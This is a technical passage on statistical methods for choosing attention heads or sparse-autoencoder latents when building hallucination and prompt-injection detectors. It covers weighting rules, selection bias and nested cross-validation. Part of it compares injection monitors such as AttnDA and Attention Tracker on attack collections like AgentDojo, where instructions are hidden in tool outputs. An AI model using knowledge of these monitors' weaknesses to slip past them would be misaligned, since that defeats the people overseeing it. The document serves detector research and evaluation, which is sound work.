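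The classifier leads by 0.08 to 0.10 every time, so the heads that TOHA discards contain useful information. But the number of heads isn't the only difference, because the classifier also sets a weight for each head and probably had many more labels. If it followed the paper's usual split, it trained on about 930 answers for Mistral-7B on CoQA, while TOHA used 150.

The CoQA scores also depend partly on how the researchers built the labels. They labelled an answer correct if it matched the reference answer exactly, and hallucinated if it had little overlap with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. This leaves out most of the unclear cases and may make the two classes differ in style as well as in truth. When the classes are that easy to separate, one head may already do well, which leaves little room for scores to improve as k increases.

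Redundancy among heads explains why performance sometimes barely changes with the number selected. If the heads largely repeat one another, a fifth of them contains nearly all the information in the full pool, as in AggTruth. Redundancy would also explain why Li and colleagues' best single head nearly matched a probe on all the heads, and why random heads did almost as well as the top 20 in Mitra and colleagues' robot model. When heads are this redundant, good performance with a few of them is not evidence that the selection method found especially informative ones.

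The number of labels matters most for a trained probe, because every extra head brings another weight to estimate. A standard approximation for linear discriminant analysis shows how much this costs. Let δ be the effect size that the best possible weights would achieve on k heads. With n independent labels, split equally between the classes, the fitted weights achieve an effect size of about

D = δ / √[(1 + 4k/(δ²n)) × n/(n − k)]

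The first factor under the root is the cost of estimating the heads' means, and the second is the cost of estimating their correlations.

Suppose 100 selected heads could reach δ = 1, an AUROC of 0.76, and all 1,024 could reach δ = 1.5, an AUROC of 0.86. The fitted probes would score as follows on fresh data:

| Independent labels | Probe on 100 heads | Probe on all 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
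| 20,000 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

With 2,000 labels, the smaller probe performs better than the full pool, although the full pool contains much more information. With 20,000 labels, the full pool performs much better. Two careful experiments on the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether more heads help, because they used different numbers of labels.

The formula describes a probe with no penalty on its weights, and it fails when there are fewer labels than heads. Penalties reduce overfitting considerably. The all-heads classifier for Llama-2-7B reached 0.96 on CoQA, although the dataset has only 750 answers for that model, fewer than its 1,024 heads. For detectors that slide a window over each answer, n is also hard to determine. AggTruth's 1,535 answers yield tens of thousands of windows if they average a few dozen tokens each. The number of independent labels could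 be anywhere between the number of answers and the number of windows, a range that includes the point where using all the heads begins to help.

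## Combining the chosen components, and choosing them with fewer labels or none

Several other ways of combining heads fall between an equal average and a trained probe, and they differ in how much they use the labels.

### From equal weights to a full probe

Averaging the chosen heads equally makes no further use of the labels. A more flexible rule, which Fan and Fan studied, weights each head by the difference between its class means divided by its variance. Each weight depends on one head alone, so the rule ignores correlations between heads.

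Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also uses the correlations between heads, which lets it subtract noise they share. Logistic regression reaches similar weights by adjusting them all at once until the probe fits the labels. A designer can also train a probe on the heads' full outputs, typically 128 numbers per head, instead of reducing each head to one number.

The table counts the numbers that each rule estimates from the labels, apart from the detector's threshold.

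| Rule | 10 heads | 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 0 |
| Separate weights (a mean difference and a variance per head) | 20 | 2,048 |
| LDA with correlations within each layer | 20 to 65 | 17,920 |
| LDA with all correlations | 65 | 525,824 |
| Logistic regression, one number per head | 10 | 1,024 |
| Logistic regression, full head outputs | 1,280 | 131,072 |

The low counts for logistic regression are misleading. Logistic regression fits its weights jointly, so the correlations affect all of them. It needs at least as many labels as LDA when the heads' values are normally distributed.

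To see what the extra flexibility buys, suppose a designer has settled on ten heads without using the labels. Five have an effect size of 0.3 and five have 0.7, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3 within each class. On fresh data, the three main rules would have roughly these AUROCs:

| Labels | Equal weights | Separate weights | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
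| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

With 50 labels, LDA does slightly worse than an equal average, although it would be the best of the three with unlimited labels. The differences are small throughout, so a designer with few labels loses little by using the equal average.

Separate weights help even less if the same labels also choose the heads. Suppose the designer ranks 1,024 useless heads by effect size on 50 labels. The observed effect sizes of the top ten will range from about 0.92 down to 0.66 by chance alone. Weights based on these effect sizes are close to equal, and their differences are noise. Weighting every head in the pool separately avoids the selection step but accumulates noise, as Fan and Fan described.

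### Why ignoring correlations can win

Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some Theory for Fisher's Linear Discriminant Function*, compared LDA with the rule that ignores correlations between features. They proved that LDA's worst-case error rate approaches 50% when the number of features grows much faster than the number of examples. LDA favors combinations of features that vary little within each class, because even a small difference in means stands out in them. In a small sample, some combinations seem to have almost no variation by chance, and LDA gives them large weights.

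They also limited what a designer can lose by ignoring correlations. Put all the heads on a common scale and consider every way of combining them with weights whose squares add up to 1. Let K be the variance of the noisiest combination divided by that of the quietest. With unlimited labels, the rule that ignores correlations keeps at least this share of the best possible effect size:

2√K / (1 + K)

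For ten heads with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, K is 3.7/0.7 = 5.3, so the rule keeps at least 73%. In the example above it keeps 84%. For 1,024 heads with the same correlation, K is about 440 and the rule is guaranteed to keep only 10%. Ignoring correlations is therefore safe for a short list, but it could lose a lot for a whole pool once labels are plentiful.

Using correlations to set the weights can also make a detector fail when the data changes. Suppose two heads have effect sizes of 0.8 and 0.4 and a correlation of 0.9. LDA weights them in the ratio 0.44 to −0.32, which cancels most of their shared noise and gives an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for an equal average. If the two effect sizes are swapped on another dataset, the equal average still scores 0.67 and weights set separately for each head score 0.65, but LDA falls to 0.39. Both heads still score faulty examples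 higher on average, but LDA's negative weight is now on the stronger head, so the detector ranks sound examples above faulty ones more often than not.

### Covariance models in AttnDA

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tried several of these rules on one detector. Their method, AttnDA, starts from the statistic that Attention Tracker uses in practice. For each head, this is the attention that goes to the instruction as a share of the attention to the instruction and the accompanying data. AttnDA keeps every head and gives it the weight

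w = (μ_attack − μ_normal) / (σ²_attack + σ²_normal)

with a small adjustment that stops the denominator from getting too close to zero.

Kawasaki and Lee trained both detectors on each of four collections of attacks and tested them on held-out examples from the same collection. Averaged over five models, Attention Tracker scored higher than AttnDA on deepset (0.98 against 0.92) and on LLMail-Inject, a set of attacks on a simulated email assistant (0.93 against 0.89). The two scored nearly the same on InjecAgent, which covers agents that use software tools. On AgentDojo, where attacks are hidden in the data that an agent's tools return, AttnDA scored 0.94 and Attention Tracker 0.62.

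The difference on AgentDojo may come from AttnDA's ability to use heads that Attention Tracker rejects, rather than from its unequal weights. In Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the five models, 41.7% of the heads paid more attention to the instruction during an AgentDojo attack. Attention Tracker's margin test rejects all of these heads, while AttnDA can give them a weight of the opposite sign. Comparing AttnDA with an equally weighted average that allowed both signs would show how much the unequal weights add.

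The covariance ablation used the same model, which has 336 heads, and trained it on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee changed only the assumption about how the heads vary together:

| What the rule estimates | AgentDojo | deepset | LLMail-Inject | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean differences only | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Also each head's variance (AttnDA) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also correlations within layers | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
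| Also correlations between layers | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Both models with correlations scored above AttnDA on AgentDojo, the collection used for training, although Kawasaki and Lee state in their list of contributions that these richer covariance models do worse even there. Elsewhere they describe a trade-off between accuracy on the training source and accuracy on other sources, which fits the results better.

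Even the ranking on AgentDojo is uncertain. The researchers had only 51 examples for training and testing combined, and the 95% interval for AttnDA's average over five models runs from 0.84 to 1.00. They also redrew the training examples at random, and about a quarter of the heads had the same sign of weight in no more than 75% of the redraws.

AttnDA was the only version that stayed above 0.8 on all three of the other collections. The version that used all correlations beat it on deepset but did no better than chance on LLMail-Inject and worse than chance on InjecAgent. The reversals resemble the two-head example, but correlations can't be the whole explanation, because the version that used only mean differences fell to 0.31 on LLMail-Inject. The ablation therefore gives some support to Bickel and Levina's preference for ignoring correlations, mainly on data that differs from the training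 set, but it used only one model and one tiny training set.

### Probes on a few sparse-autoencoder latents

A designer can also limit fitting by training a probe on only a few latents of a sparse autoencoder. If one latent responds to harassment, very few labelled examples should be enough to find it and train a probe on it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. The researchers ranked latents by the absolute difference between their class means, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on all of the layer's activations. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, once with latent-based probes among the options and once without.

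With up to 1,024 training examples, a latent-based probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. A method can score best on validation data by luck, so adding an option can lower test performance. Latent-based probes also gave no meaningful average gain when training examples were scarce or when the researchers varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, although they had the best validation score on up to 40 tasks in these tests.

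The researchers then flipped the labels of up to half the training examples. This also corrupted the validation data, so they compared a 128-latent probe directly with ordinary logistic regression. The latent probe did worse on average.

In the last test, the researchers trained probes on the original texts for eight tasks and tested them on altered ones, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Performance often fell more for the latent-based probes than for logistic regression. Some of the chosen latents were evidently tied to the training texts. On two tasks, the researchers asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the top one, which raised the AUROC on altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052. On a third task, they concluded that the probe needed all eight.

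Using only a few latents prevents less overfitting than it seems to, because they are chosen from a large pool. The sparse autoencoders in these tests had about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. With 50 labels, the best of 131,000 independent useless latents would reach an AUROC of about 0.86 on those labels by chance. Many latents are almost always zero, so the real figure is probably lower. An ordinary probe with a penalty on its weights limits fitting without this search.

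Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, got better results with latents. They built probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their sparse autoencoder had about 512,000 latents. They took each latent's highest value in the text, ranked the latents the same way, and varied both the number of latents kept and the number of positive training examples.

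About 1,000 latents worked best regardless of how many examples were available. Tillman and Mossing penalised the probe's weights, which may have limited the damage from extra latents when the training set was small. The exact number of latents made little difference. For harassment, ten latents were competitive with 1,000 when the probe had the most training data.

These probes generally beat a probe on the raw activations at the last token, except on sentiment with few labels. Much of the advantage seems to come from searching the whole text, because probes on latents at the last token alone usually did much worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* used only the last token in its main tests, which may partly explain why latents looked less useful there. The two works' results are closer on shifted data, where Tillman and Mossing found that their latent-based probes carried over less well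 than the raw probe in two of four tests, most clearly from English to other languages.

Tillman and Mossing added a question to the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question. This was the most helpful method with few labels, and it did not involve selecting components. It improved most on an ordinary probe when positive examples were scarce. They also tried asking the model the question and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No", which requires no labels. This was a strong baseline, but with enough labels all the main probes could beat it, by a wide margin when detecting wrong answers to factual questions.

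### Choosing heads by what they do

A designer can select heads without labels by ranking them on a behaviour that is easy to measure and ought to relate to the fault. This method cannot fit noise in the labels, however many heads there are to choose from.

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, rank heads by how strongly they copy. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came after it, which helps the model continue a passage it has already read. To find these heads, the researchers feed the model a sequence of L random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and compute for each head

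induction score = (1/L) Σ α(L + j, 1 + j)

where α(t, s) is the attention weight from position t to position s and the sum runs over j from 1 to L. At position L + j the model meets the jth token for the second time, and position 1 + j holds the token that came after it the first time.

With three random tokens X, Y and Z, the input is X Y Z X Y Z. At the second X (position 4), a perfect induction head attends to the first Y (position 2). If a head puts weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on the right positions for the three repeated tokens, its score is the mean, 0.7. Using more random sequences makes the ranking more precise and takes some computation, but requires no annotation.

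INTRYGUE then checks whether the top k induction heads are active while the model answers. An inactive head tends to put most of its attention on one unimportant token, such as a punctuation mark. INTRYGUE measures this with the sink rate, which is the largest average attention weight that the answer's tokens put on any single token. It multiplies the sink rate by the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, so an uncertain answer gets a lower hallucination score if the induction heads were copying.

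There is good evidence that these heads matter. Kuleshova and colleagues took correct CoQA answers with strong induction and replaced the outputs of the top five induction heads with their averages. This made the model less certain and lowered the probability it gave to the correct answer, and both effects were larger than when they replaced the outputs of five random heads. The average sink rate of the top five heads separated hallucinated from grounded answers with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.73 in four combinations of model and dataset.

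The AUROC of INTRYGUE stayed stable as k went from 1 to 10, at least for the version that averages over heads and tokens. Kuleshova and colleagues conclude that users can fix k at a value such as 5 and need no labelled validation data. But for their main results they set aside 40% of each dataset to choose k, about 610 labelled answers for Mistral-7B on CoQA, so those results do not show how INTRYGUE performs when k is fixed in advance.

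The curve may also be flat because the entropy, which is the same for every k, dominates the score. For Mistral-7B on CoQA, average entropy alone reaches 0.83 and the averaging version of INTRYGUE reaches 0.82, so changing the number of heads could hardly have made a difference there. A plot of the sink rate's own AUROC against k would be more informative.

Copying heads did well without entropy in one test of TOHA and badly in another. Bazarova and colleagues replaced the heads chosen with labels by the four heads that copy most strongly:

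| Model and test data | Four copying heads | Heads chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The differences for Llama-2-7B are about as large as chance would produce with test sets of this size, so the labels may have added nothing. The loss of 0.12 for Mistral-7B on CoQA is far too large to be due to chance. Since the task is the same for both models, the heads most useful to TOHA in Mistral-7B must either do something other than copying or copy in a way that the ranking misses.

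### A choice of heads for each input

RAUQ, another hallucination detector, chooses its heads separately for each answer. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) report that some heads usually attend strongly to the previous token, but much less when the model writes something false. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B falsely stated that Henry VIII holds a falcon in a portrait, and one such head's attention to the previous token dropped sharply at "falcon".

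For an answer of N tokens, RAUQ picks the head in each layer with the highest

(1/(N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − 1)

where a(i, i − 1) is the attention weight from token i to the token before it and the sum runs from the second token to the last. It combines this head's weights with the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, carrying low confidence forward from one token to the next. The final score is that of the most uncertain layer among the middle third or so of the model.

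Vazhentsev and colleagues checked whether labels would improve the choice of heads. Using 100 validation examples per task, they picked the best head in each layer and kept it fixed for all inputs. They report results as a prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers helps no more than discarding random ones, and 1 if it helps as much as possible. Averaged over 12 datasets, the label-free choice scored 0.395 and the labelled choice 0.394. The two scores differed by at most 0.015 on any dataset.

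One reason may be that the label-free rule often picks the same head for nearly every input. In a translation task, it did so for more than 90% of the inputs in 8 of the 13 middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and on CoQA in 5 of the 13. A second reason is that heads are only part of RAUQ. In the main results for this model, token probabilities alone, averaged as perplexity, scored 0.370 and RAUQ scored 0.413, so the choice of heads can raise or lower the score only to a limited extent.

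Choosing heads has a clearer effect in a detector that doesn't use token probabilities. Vazhentsev and colleagues applied their selection rule to Attention Score, an existing method that averages over heads. Restricted to attention among the answer's own tokens, Attention Score rose from 0.101 to 0.144, still far below the score for perplexity.

RAUQ also needs a few labels, to choose the setting that balances token probabilities against attention. The researchers chose its value on a small labelled set from outside the test data, then used that value for every base model and task. The risk of overfitting is small because they tuned one number rather than choosing among hundreds of heads.

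### What label-free selection gives up

A label-free ranking can fail when its underlying assumption doesn't hold. INTRYGUE relies on the assumption that the model copies well-grounded answers, but it may not have copied a correct "yes" or "no". Yes/no answers make up about 8–13% of the CoQA answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, Kuleshova and colleagues found that INTRYGUE wrongly flagged 43% of the correct yes/no answers, compared with 31% for entropy alone. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 40% and 38%.

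The idea also determines whether a high or a low score indicates an attack. A designer who assumes that attacks draw attention away from the instruction will get this wrong for the AgentDojo heads described above, and will have no way to discover the mistake without labels.

A label-free list compares best with a labelled one when labels are few, because more labels improve only the labelled list. In the earlier pool with 20 real heads and no correlations, ranking on 50 labels puts four or five real heads in the top ten, so a list based on a hypothesis about mechanism needs only that many to match it. With 400 labels, nearly all of the labelled top ten are real, and the hypothesis-based list would have to be almost perfect. Trained detectors likewise beat the label-free method RAUQ when they were trained on the task in question, but fell well below it on tasks left out of their training.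 On ten datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ averaged 0.432, while Lookback Lens reached 0.495 and another supervised attention-based method reached 0.538 with training on the task.

The designer can also combine the two approaches, for example by using induction scores to shortlist 20 heads and then ranking only those on 50 labels. The best of 20 useless heads would score about 0.65 on average, compared with 0.77 for the best of 1,024. If the shortlist includes a head with a true AUROC of 0.75, a useless head will outrank it in about one selection set in eight. Without the shortlist, the designer would need 100 labels to do as well. The shortlist helps only if it includes the good head, and for Mistral-7B on CoQA, a shortlist of copying heads might well leave it out.

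## Measuring the detector's accuracy without reusing the selection labels

A detector's AUROC is trustworthy only when measured on examples that weren't used to build it. A designer with 100 labelled answers can hardly spare any for a separate test, so the usual solution is cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn. This works only if the designer repeats every step that uses the labels, including the choice of heads, on the remaining data each time.

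### Choosing the heads before cross-validating

The common mistake is to rank the heads on all 100 labels, keep the best ten, and then cross-validate only the probe that combines them. This procedure uses the labels of the held-out answers to choose the heads, even though the probe never trains on those answers.

The resulting error, known as selection bias, can be very large. Suppose all 1,024 heads are useless and independent, and the designer averages the ten that rank highest on 100 labels. An equal average has no weights to train, so cross-validation returns the average's AUROC on the selection set, about 0.88. The detector's AUROC on new answers would be 0.5.

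*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) demonstrated the problem on two cancer datasets. One measured 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal), and the other measured 7,129 genes in 72 samples from two types of leukaemia. Earlier papers had reported error rates near zero using only two or three genes.

In one experiment they added genes one at a time to a linear discriminant rule, guided by leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out a single sample at a time. With three genes, the error was 6.5% on the colon data and 0% on the leukaemia data. When they repeated the gene selection inside each of ten folds, the error rose to about 5% for leukaemia, and for colon it settled at about 15% once the rule had eight or more genes. They had already used all the samples to cut each pool to 400 genes, so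 even these figures may be slightly low.

To check the corrected estimates, they split the colon data in half 50 times, each time selecting genes for a support vector machine on one half and testing it on the other. The average test error was at least 17.5% for every number of genes. Ten-fold cross-validation, with the selection repeated inside each fold, gave an estimate close to the test error.

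They also shuffled the colon labels 20 times, so any link between genes and labels was due to chance. Cross-validating only the classifier gave an average error of about 10% with eight genes and close to zero with 128. Repeating the gene selection in each fold gave an error of 40–45%, close to the 46% expected from guessing at random in proportion to the class sizes.

Removing six colon samples whose labels other researchers had doubted nearly eliminated the bias. If the classes are easy to separate, the true error is already near zero and selection can't lower it much further. A detector tested only on clear-cut answers, like the CoQA answers described earlier, may therefore show little selection bias on those answers and much more on ordinary ones.

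The bias also depends on how extensively the designer searches. Lecocke and Hess (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Univariate and Genetic Algorithm-Based Feature Selection*, measured it on six gene-expression datasets. The bias averaged 3 percentage points when they ranked genes one at a time, as most detectors rank heads, and about 8 when an algorithm searched for good groups of genes.

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, simulated datasets with 50 features and selected ten of them. When ten of the 50 features had a real effect size of 0.5, properly measured accuracy rose gradually with the number of samples, reaching about 77% at around 700. Selecting features and tuning the classifier on all the data before measuring accuracy often gave a perfect score with fewer than 60 samples. They also reviewed 55 studies that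 used machine learning to identify autism and found that smaller studies reported higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. Faulty validation could produce this pattern, but so could a tendency to publish small studies only when they succeed.

### Choosing k and the method

Even if the ranking is repeated in each fold, the reported AUROC tends to be too high when the designer tries several values of k and reports the best cross-validated result. Varma and Simon, in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 features of pure noise, so the true error was 50%. For one classifier, they chose the setting that controlled how many features it used by minimizing cross-validated error, and that minimum error averaged 37.8%. A second classifier selected three features again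 in every fold, and only its two tuning parameters were chosen using the cross-validation results. Its lowest error still averaged 41.7%.

Varma and Simon's remedy was nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop measures the error on samples that the inner loop never sees. It gave an average error of 54.2% on noise and 35.3% on data with ten real features, where the true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't explain the result on noise, where the true error is 50% for any number of samples. A more likely reason is that leaving out a sample moves its class mean away from it, which makes the sample look as if it belongs to the other class. Holding out equal numbers from both classes avoids this.

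McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, measured the two biases separately. They predicted whether breast cancer would spread in 78 patients, starting from 5,422 genes:

| Steps repeated in each fold | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| Training the classifier on the same eight genes | 15% |
| Also choosing the eight genes | 29% |
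| Also choosing the number of genes | 37% |

A classifier that used all the genes also had an error of 37%, so selecting genes had not measurably improved accuracy. With 240 patients, the last correction raised the error only from 26% to 28%.

Trying several methods and reporting the best one introduces the same bias. In the shuffled colon data that Boulesteix and Strobl used, the best of 124 classifier variants had a median error of 31%, while the typical variant had 43%. When they fixed the number of genes and the ranking score, and chose only among ten types of classifier and a few settings, the lowest error was still 34%, so most of the bias came from the choice of classifier and settings. Trying five attention statistics and publishing only the best result is much the same.

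### A procedure for 100 labels

Suppose a designer has 50 hallucinated and 50 sound answers. Nested cross-validation then has six steps:

1. Divide the answers into ten folds, each with five hallucinated and five sound answers. Keep answers about the same document or question in one fold, as far as possible.
2. Set one fold aside and treat the other nine as inner folds. For each inner fold, rank the heads on the other 80 answers and compute the AUROC on its ten answers for every k under consideration. Choose the k with the highest average.
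3. Rank the heads again on all 90 answers and keep the top k. Use only these 90 answers to set each head's scale and direction, any weights, and the threshold.
4. Score the ten answers in the fold set aside and compute their AUROC.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other nine folds, so that each answer gets one score from a detector built without it. Average the ten AUROCs.
6. Apply steps 2 and 3 to all 100 answers to build the final detector.

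The designer computes AUROC within each fold because the ten detectors may use different heads, and their scores may not be comparable. Averaging the ten AUROCs loses little precision. For a detector that performs at chance, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.061, compared with 0.058 for a single AUROC on 100 answers. The whole procedure ranks the heads about 110 times, which takes little compute if the designer stores the heads' values.

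Steps that use no labels, such as computing induction scores, can stay outside the loops. Fixing k in advance removes the inner loop altogether.

### The procedure and the final list of heads

The ten detectors in the outer loop may each use a different list of heads. Their average AUROC therefore estimates how well the procedure works with 90 labels, rather than directly measuring the final list.

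Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a version of this for ordinary linear regression. Cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets more accurately than it estimates the error of the model actually fitted. They found the same for data splitting and the bootstrap. In the earlier pool with 20 real heads, the AUROC of ten heads chosen on 50 labels varied between selection sets with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the linear result carries over to detectors, cross-validation will give little warning to a designer who gets a poor list. Testing that list directly requires fresh labelled answers.

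Cross-validation also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Each answer is used to build the detectors that are tested on other answers, so the errors are correlated. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, which is close to having 100 labels and 1,024 heads. The usual 90% confidence intervals missed the true error 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve 90% coverage.

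They propose getting better intervals by rerunning cross-validation on many subsets of the data. Confusingly, they call this method nested cross-validation too. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) points out that each run requires many model fits. That is less of an obstacle when fitting consists of ranking stored head values.

### One split, nested cross-validation or the bootstrap

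The simplest alternative is to split the labels once. According to *nestedcv*, a paper on software for nested cross-validation, the typical split is two thirds for building the detector and one third for testing it. The table compares the standard deviations of the two estimates for a detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 and balanced classes.

| Labels | One split | Nested cross-validation, errors independent | Nested cross-validation, 1.6 times as wide |
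|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The last column is only a rough guide because the factor of 1.6 comes from a simulation of error rates with a different classifier. If that factor is about right, nested cross-validation is only slightly more precise than a single split.

Nested cross-validation has a clearer advantage over a single split in bias. With 100 labels, one split leaves 67 for building the detector, while ten-fold cross-validation leaves 90. In the uncorrelated pool with 20 real heads and k = 10, a detector has an average AUROC of about 0.73 with 67 labels, 0.78 with 90 and 0.80 with all 100. One split therefore underestimates the final detector's AUROC by about 0.07, and nested cross-validation underestimates it by about 0.02.

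A single split, however, tests a specific list of heads. If a designer deploys the detector built on the 67 labels without refitting it, the held-out labels give a direct estimate of its accuracy, and the ordinary confidence interval applies. Boulesteix and Strobl recommend a separate validation set for samples of roughly 150 or more.

The bootstrap draws 100 answers with replacement from the 100 available. On average a draw includes about 63 different answers. The designer builds a detector on the draw, tests it on the answers left out, and repeats this many times. The average error on the left-out answers, B, tends to be too high because each detector has seen only 63 different answers. The .632 estimator corrects for this by mixing in A, the error on the selection set itself:

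0.368A + 0.632B

The correction fails when selection overfits badly. If all the heads are useless and the detector fits the selection set perfectly, A is 0 and B is 50%, so the estimate is 32%. The .632+ estimator fixes this by replacing 0.632 with a weight

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368r), where r = (B − A) / (G − A)

and giving A the remaining weight, 1 − w. G is the error expected if the labels had nothing to do with the data. In the example, G is 50%, so r and w are both 1 and the estimate is 50%, as it should be.

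Ambroise and McLachlan compared this estimator with ten-fold cross-validation on training sets of 31 colon samples. The bootstrap was more biased but varied less, and its overall error was slightly smaller. The bootstrap is therefore a reasonable choice with very few labels. If the designer also tunes k with an inner cross-validation, all copies of an answer in a bootstrap draw must stay in the same fold. Otherwise the inner cross-validation tests detectors on answers used to build them.

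### Two controls

The first control is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole procedure, including the ranking and the choice of k, perhaps 200 times. If every fold has equal numbers of each class, the AUROCs should average 0.5. A clearly higher average means information about the held-out labels is leaking into the detector.

The shuffled runs also show how high an AUROC can be by chance. With 100 labels, their AUROCs have a standard deviation of at least 0.06, so the real detector needs an AUROC of at least about 0.60 to beat 95% of them. If b of N shuffled runs have an AUROC at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1).

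The designer needs to repeat the selection on the shuffled labels. Keeping the heads chosen with the real labels and shuffling only before training the probe would give an average near 0.5, even if the original result was entirely due to selection bias.

The second control replaces the chosen heads with random ones from the same layers. If the detector uses two heads from layer 12 and three from layer 20, the designer draws the same number at random from each layer, combines them in the same way, and tests them on the same held-out answers. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a distribution to compare with the real detector. If the chosen heads do no better than the random ones, almost any heads from those layers would have worked about as well. Drawing from the whole model instead would mix the benefit of choosing good heads with the benefit of choosing good layers.

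A comparison with randomly chosen components can also reveal a bad ranking score that passes a stability check. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* reports that two ways of ranking genes, relative entropy and Bhattacharyya distance, gave more stable lists than random selection but less accurate predictions. Both scores favoured genes with a few extreme values, almost regardless of the labels.

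Comparing the chosen heads with random ones does not reveal leakage. In the example with 1,024 useless heads, the chosen ten score 0.88 on the selection set and ten random ones score about 0.5, so the selection appears to have worked well. Both controls also fail to detect shortcuts, such as the heads described earlier that respond to the length of an answer.

### How many test examples

The width of a finished detector's confidence interval depends mainly on the number of test examples in the smaller class. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for balanced classes, based on the AUROC's standard error and assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread.

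| Test examples | True AUROC 0.75 | True AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 0.13 | ± 0.08 |
| 150 | ± 0.08 | ± 0.05 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.03 | ± 0.02 |

With 50 test answers, half of them hallucinated, a measured AUROC of 0.75 is compatible with a true value between about 0.62 and 0.88. The interval is about as wide with 150 test answers if only 15 of them are hallucinated.

Comparing two detectors is easier if both score the same answers, because much of the luck affects both equally. Suppose a designer wants to know whether averaging ten heads is better than averaging the top five, and the true AUROCs are 0.77 and 0.75. The list of ten contains the list of five, so the two scores are strongly correlated. The correlation within a class is 0.71 if the heads are uncorrelated, and 0.92 if every pair of heads has a correlation of 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual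 5% level, the designer needs about this many test answers, half of them hallucinated:

| Comparison | Test answers |
|---|---|
| Different answers for each detector | 8,800 for each |
| Same answers, uncorrelated heads | 2,900 |
| Same answers, heads correlated at 0.3 | 850 |

With 150 shared test answers, the difference has a standard error of 0.017 to 0.031, so a true gain of 0.02 is about the size of the noise. A published curve of AUROC against k, measured on a few hundred answers, can therefore show a large peak but not whether k = 5 or k = 10 is better. These figures also apply only to two particular lists, so the designer would have to repeat the comparison on many selection sets to learn which k works better in general.

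### A checklist for published claims

- Which labels ranked the heads, which set k, and which measured the AUROC? The last group should have no examples in common with the first two.
- If the researchers used cross-validation, did they repeat the ranking and the choice of k in every fold?
- Did they keep related examples together, such as answers about the same document or the normal and attacked versions of one sentence?
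- How many statistics, prompts and methods did they try? Dupuy and Simon, in *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome*, recommend reporting the results of every algorithm tested, as Boulesteix and Strobl note.
- How many test examples are in the smaller class? With 25 in each class, an AUROC near 0.75 is uncertain by about 0.13 either way.
- Did the competing detectors score the same test examples, and is there an interval for the difference between them?
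- Does the detector beat both shuffled labels, with the selection repeated each time, and random heads from the same layers?

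## Whether a selection carries over to new datasets and new models

Cross-validation and held-out test sets estimate accuracy on new examples from the same source. To measure how much accuracy drops on a new dataset, a designer needs labelled examples from a different source. If the model also changes, the new one may have nothing that corresponds to the chosen heads.

### Claims that the same heads work everywhere

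Bazarova and colleagues compared each head's difference in class means, Δ, across three datasets. The same four heads of Mistral-7B and the same three of Llama-2-7B stood out on every dataset. This consistency seems to depend on TOHA's statistic, because when the researchers ranked heads by attention entropy and two other measures, the best heads on MS MARCO did not separate the classes on CoQA.

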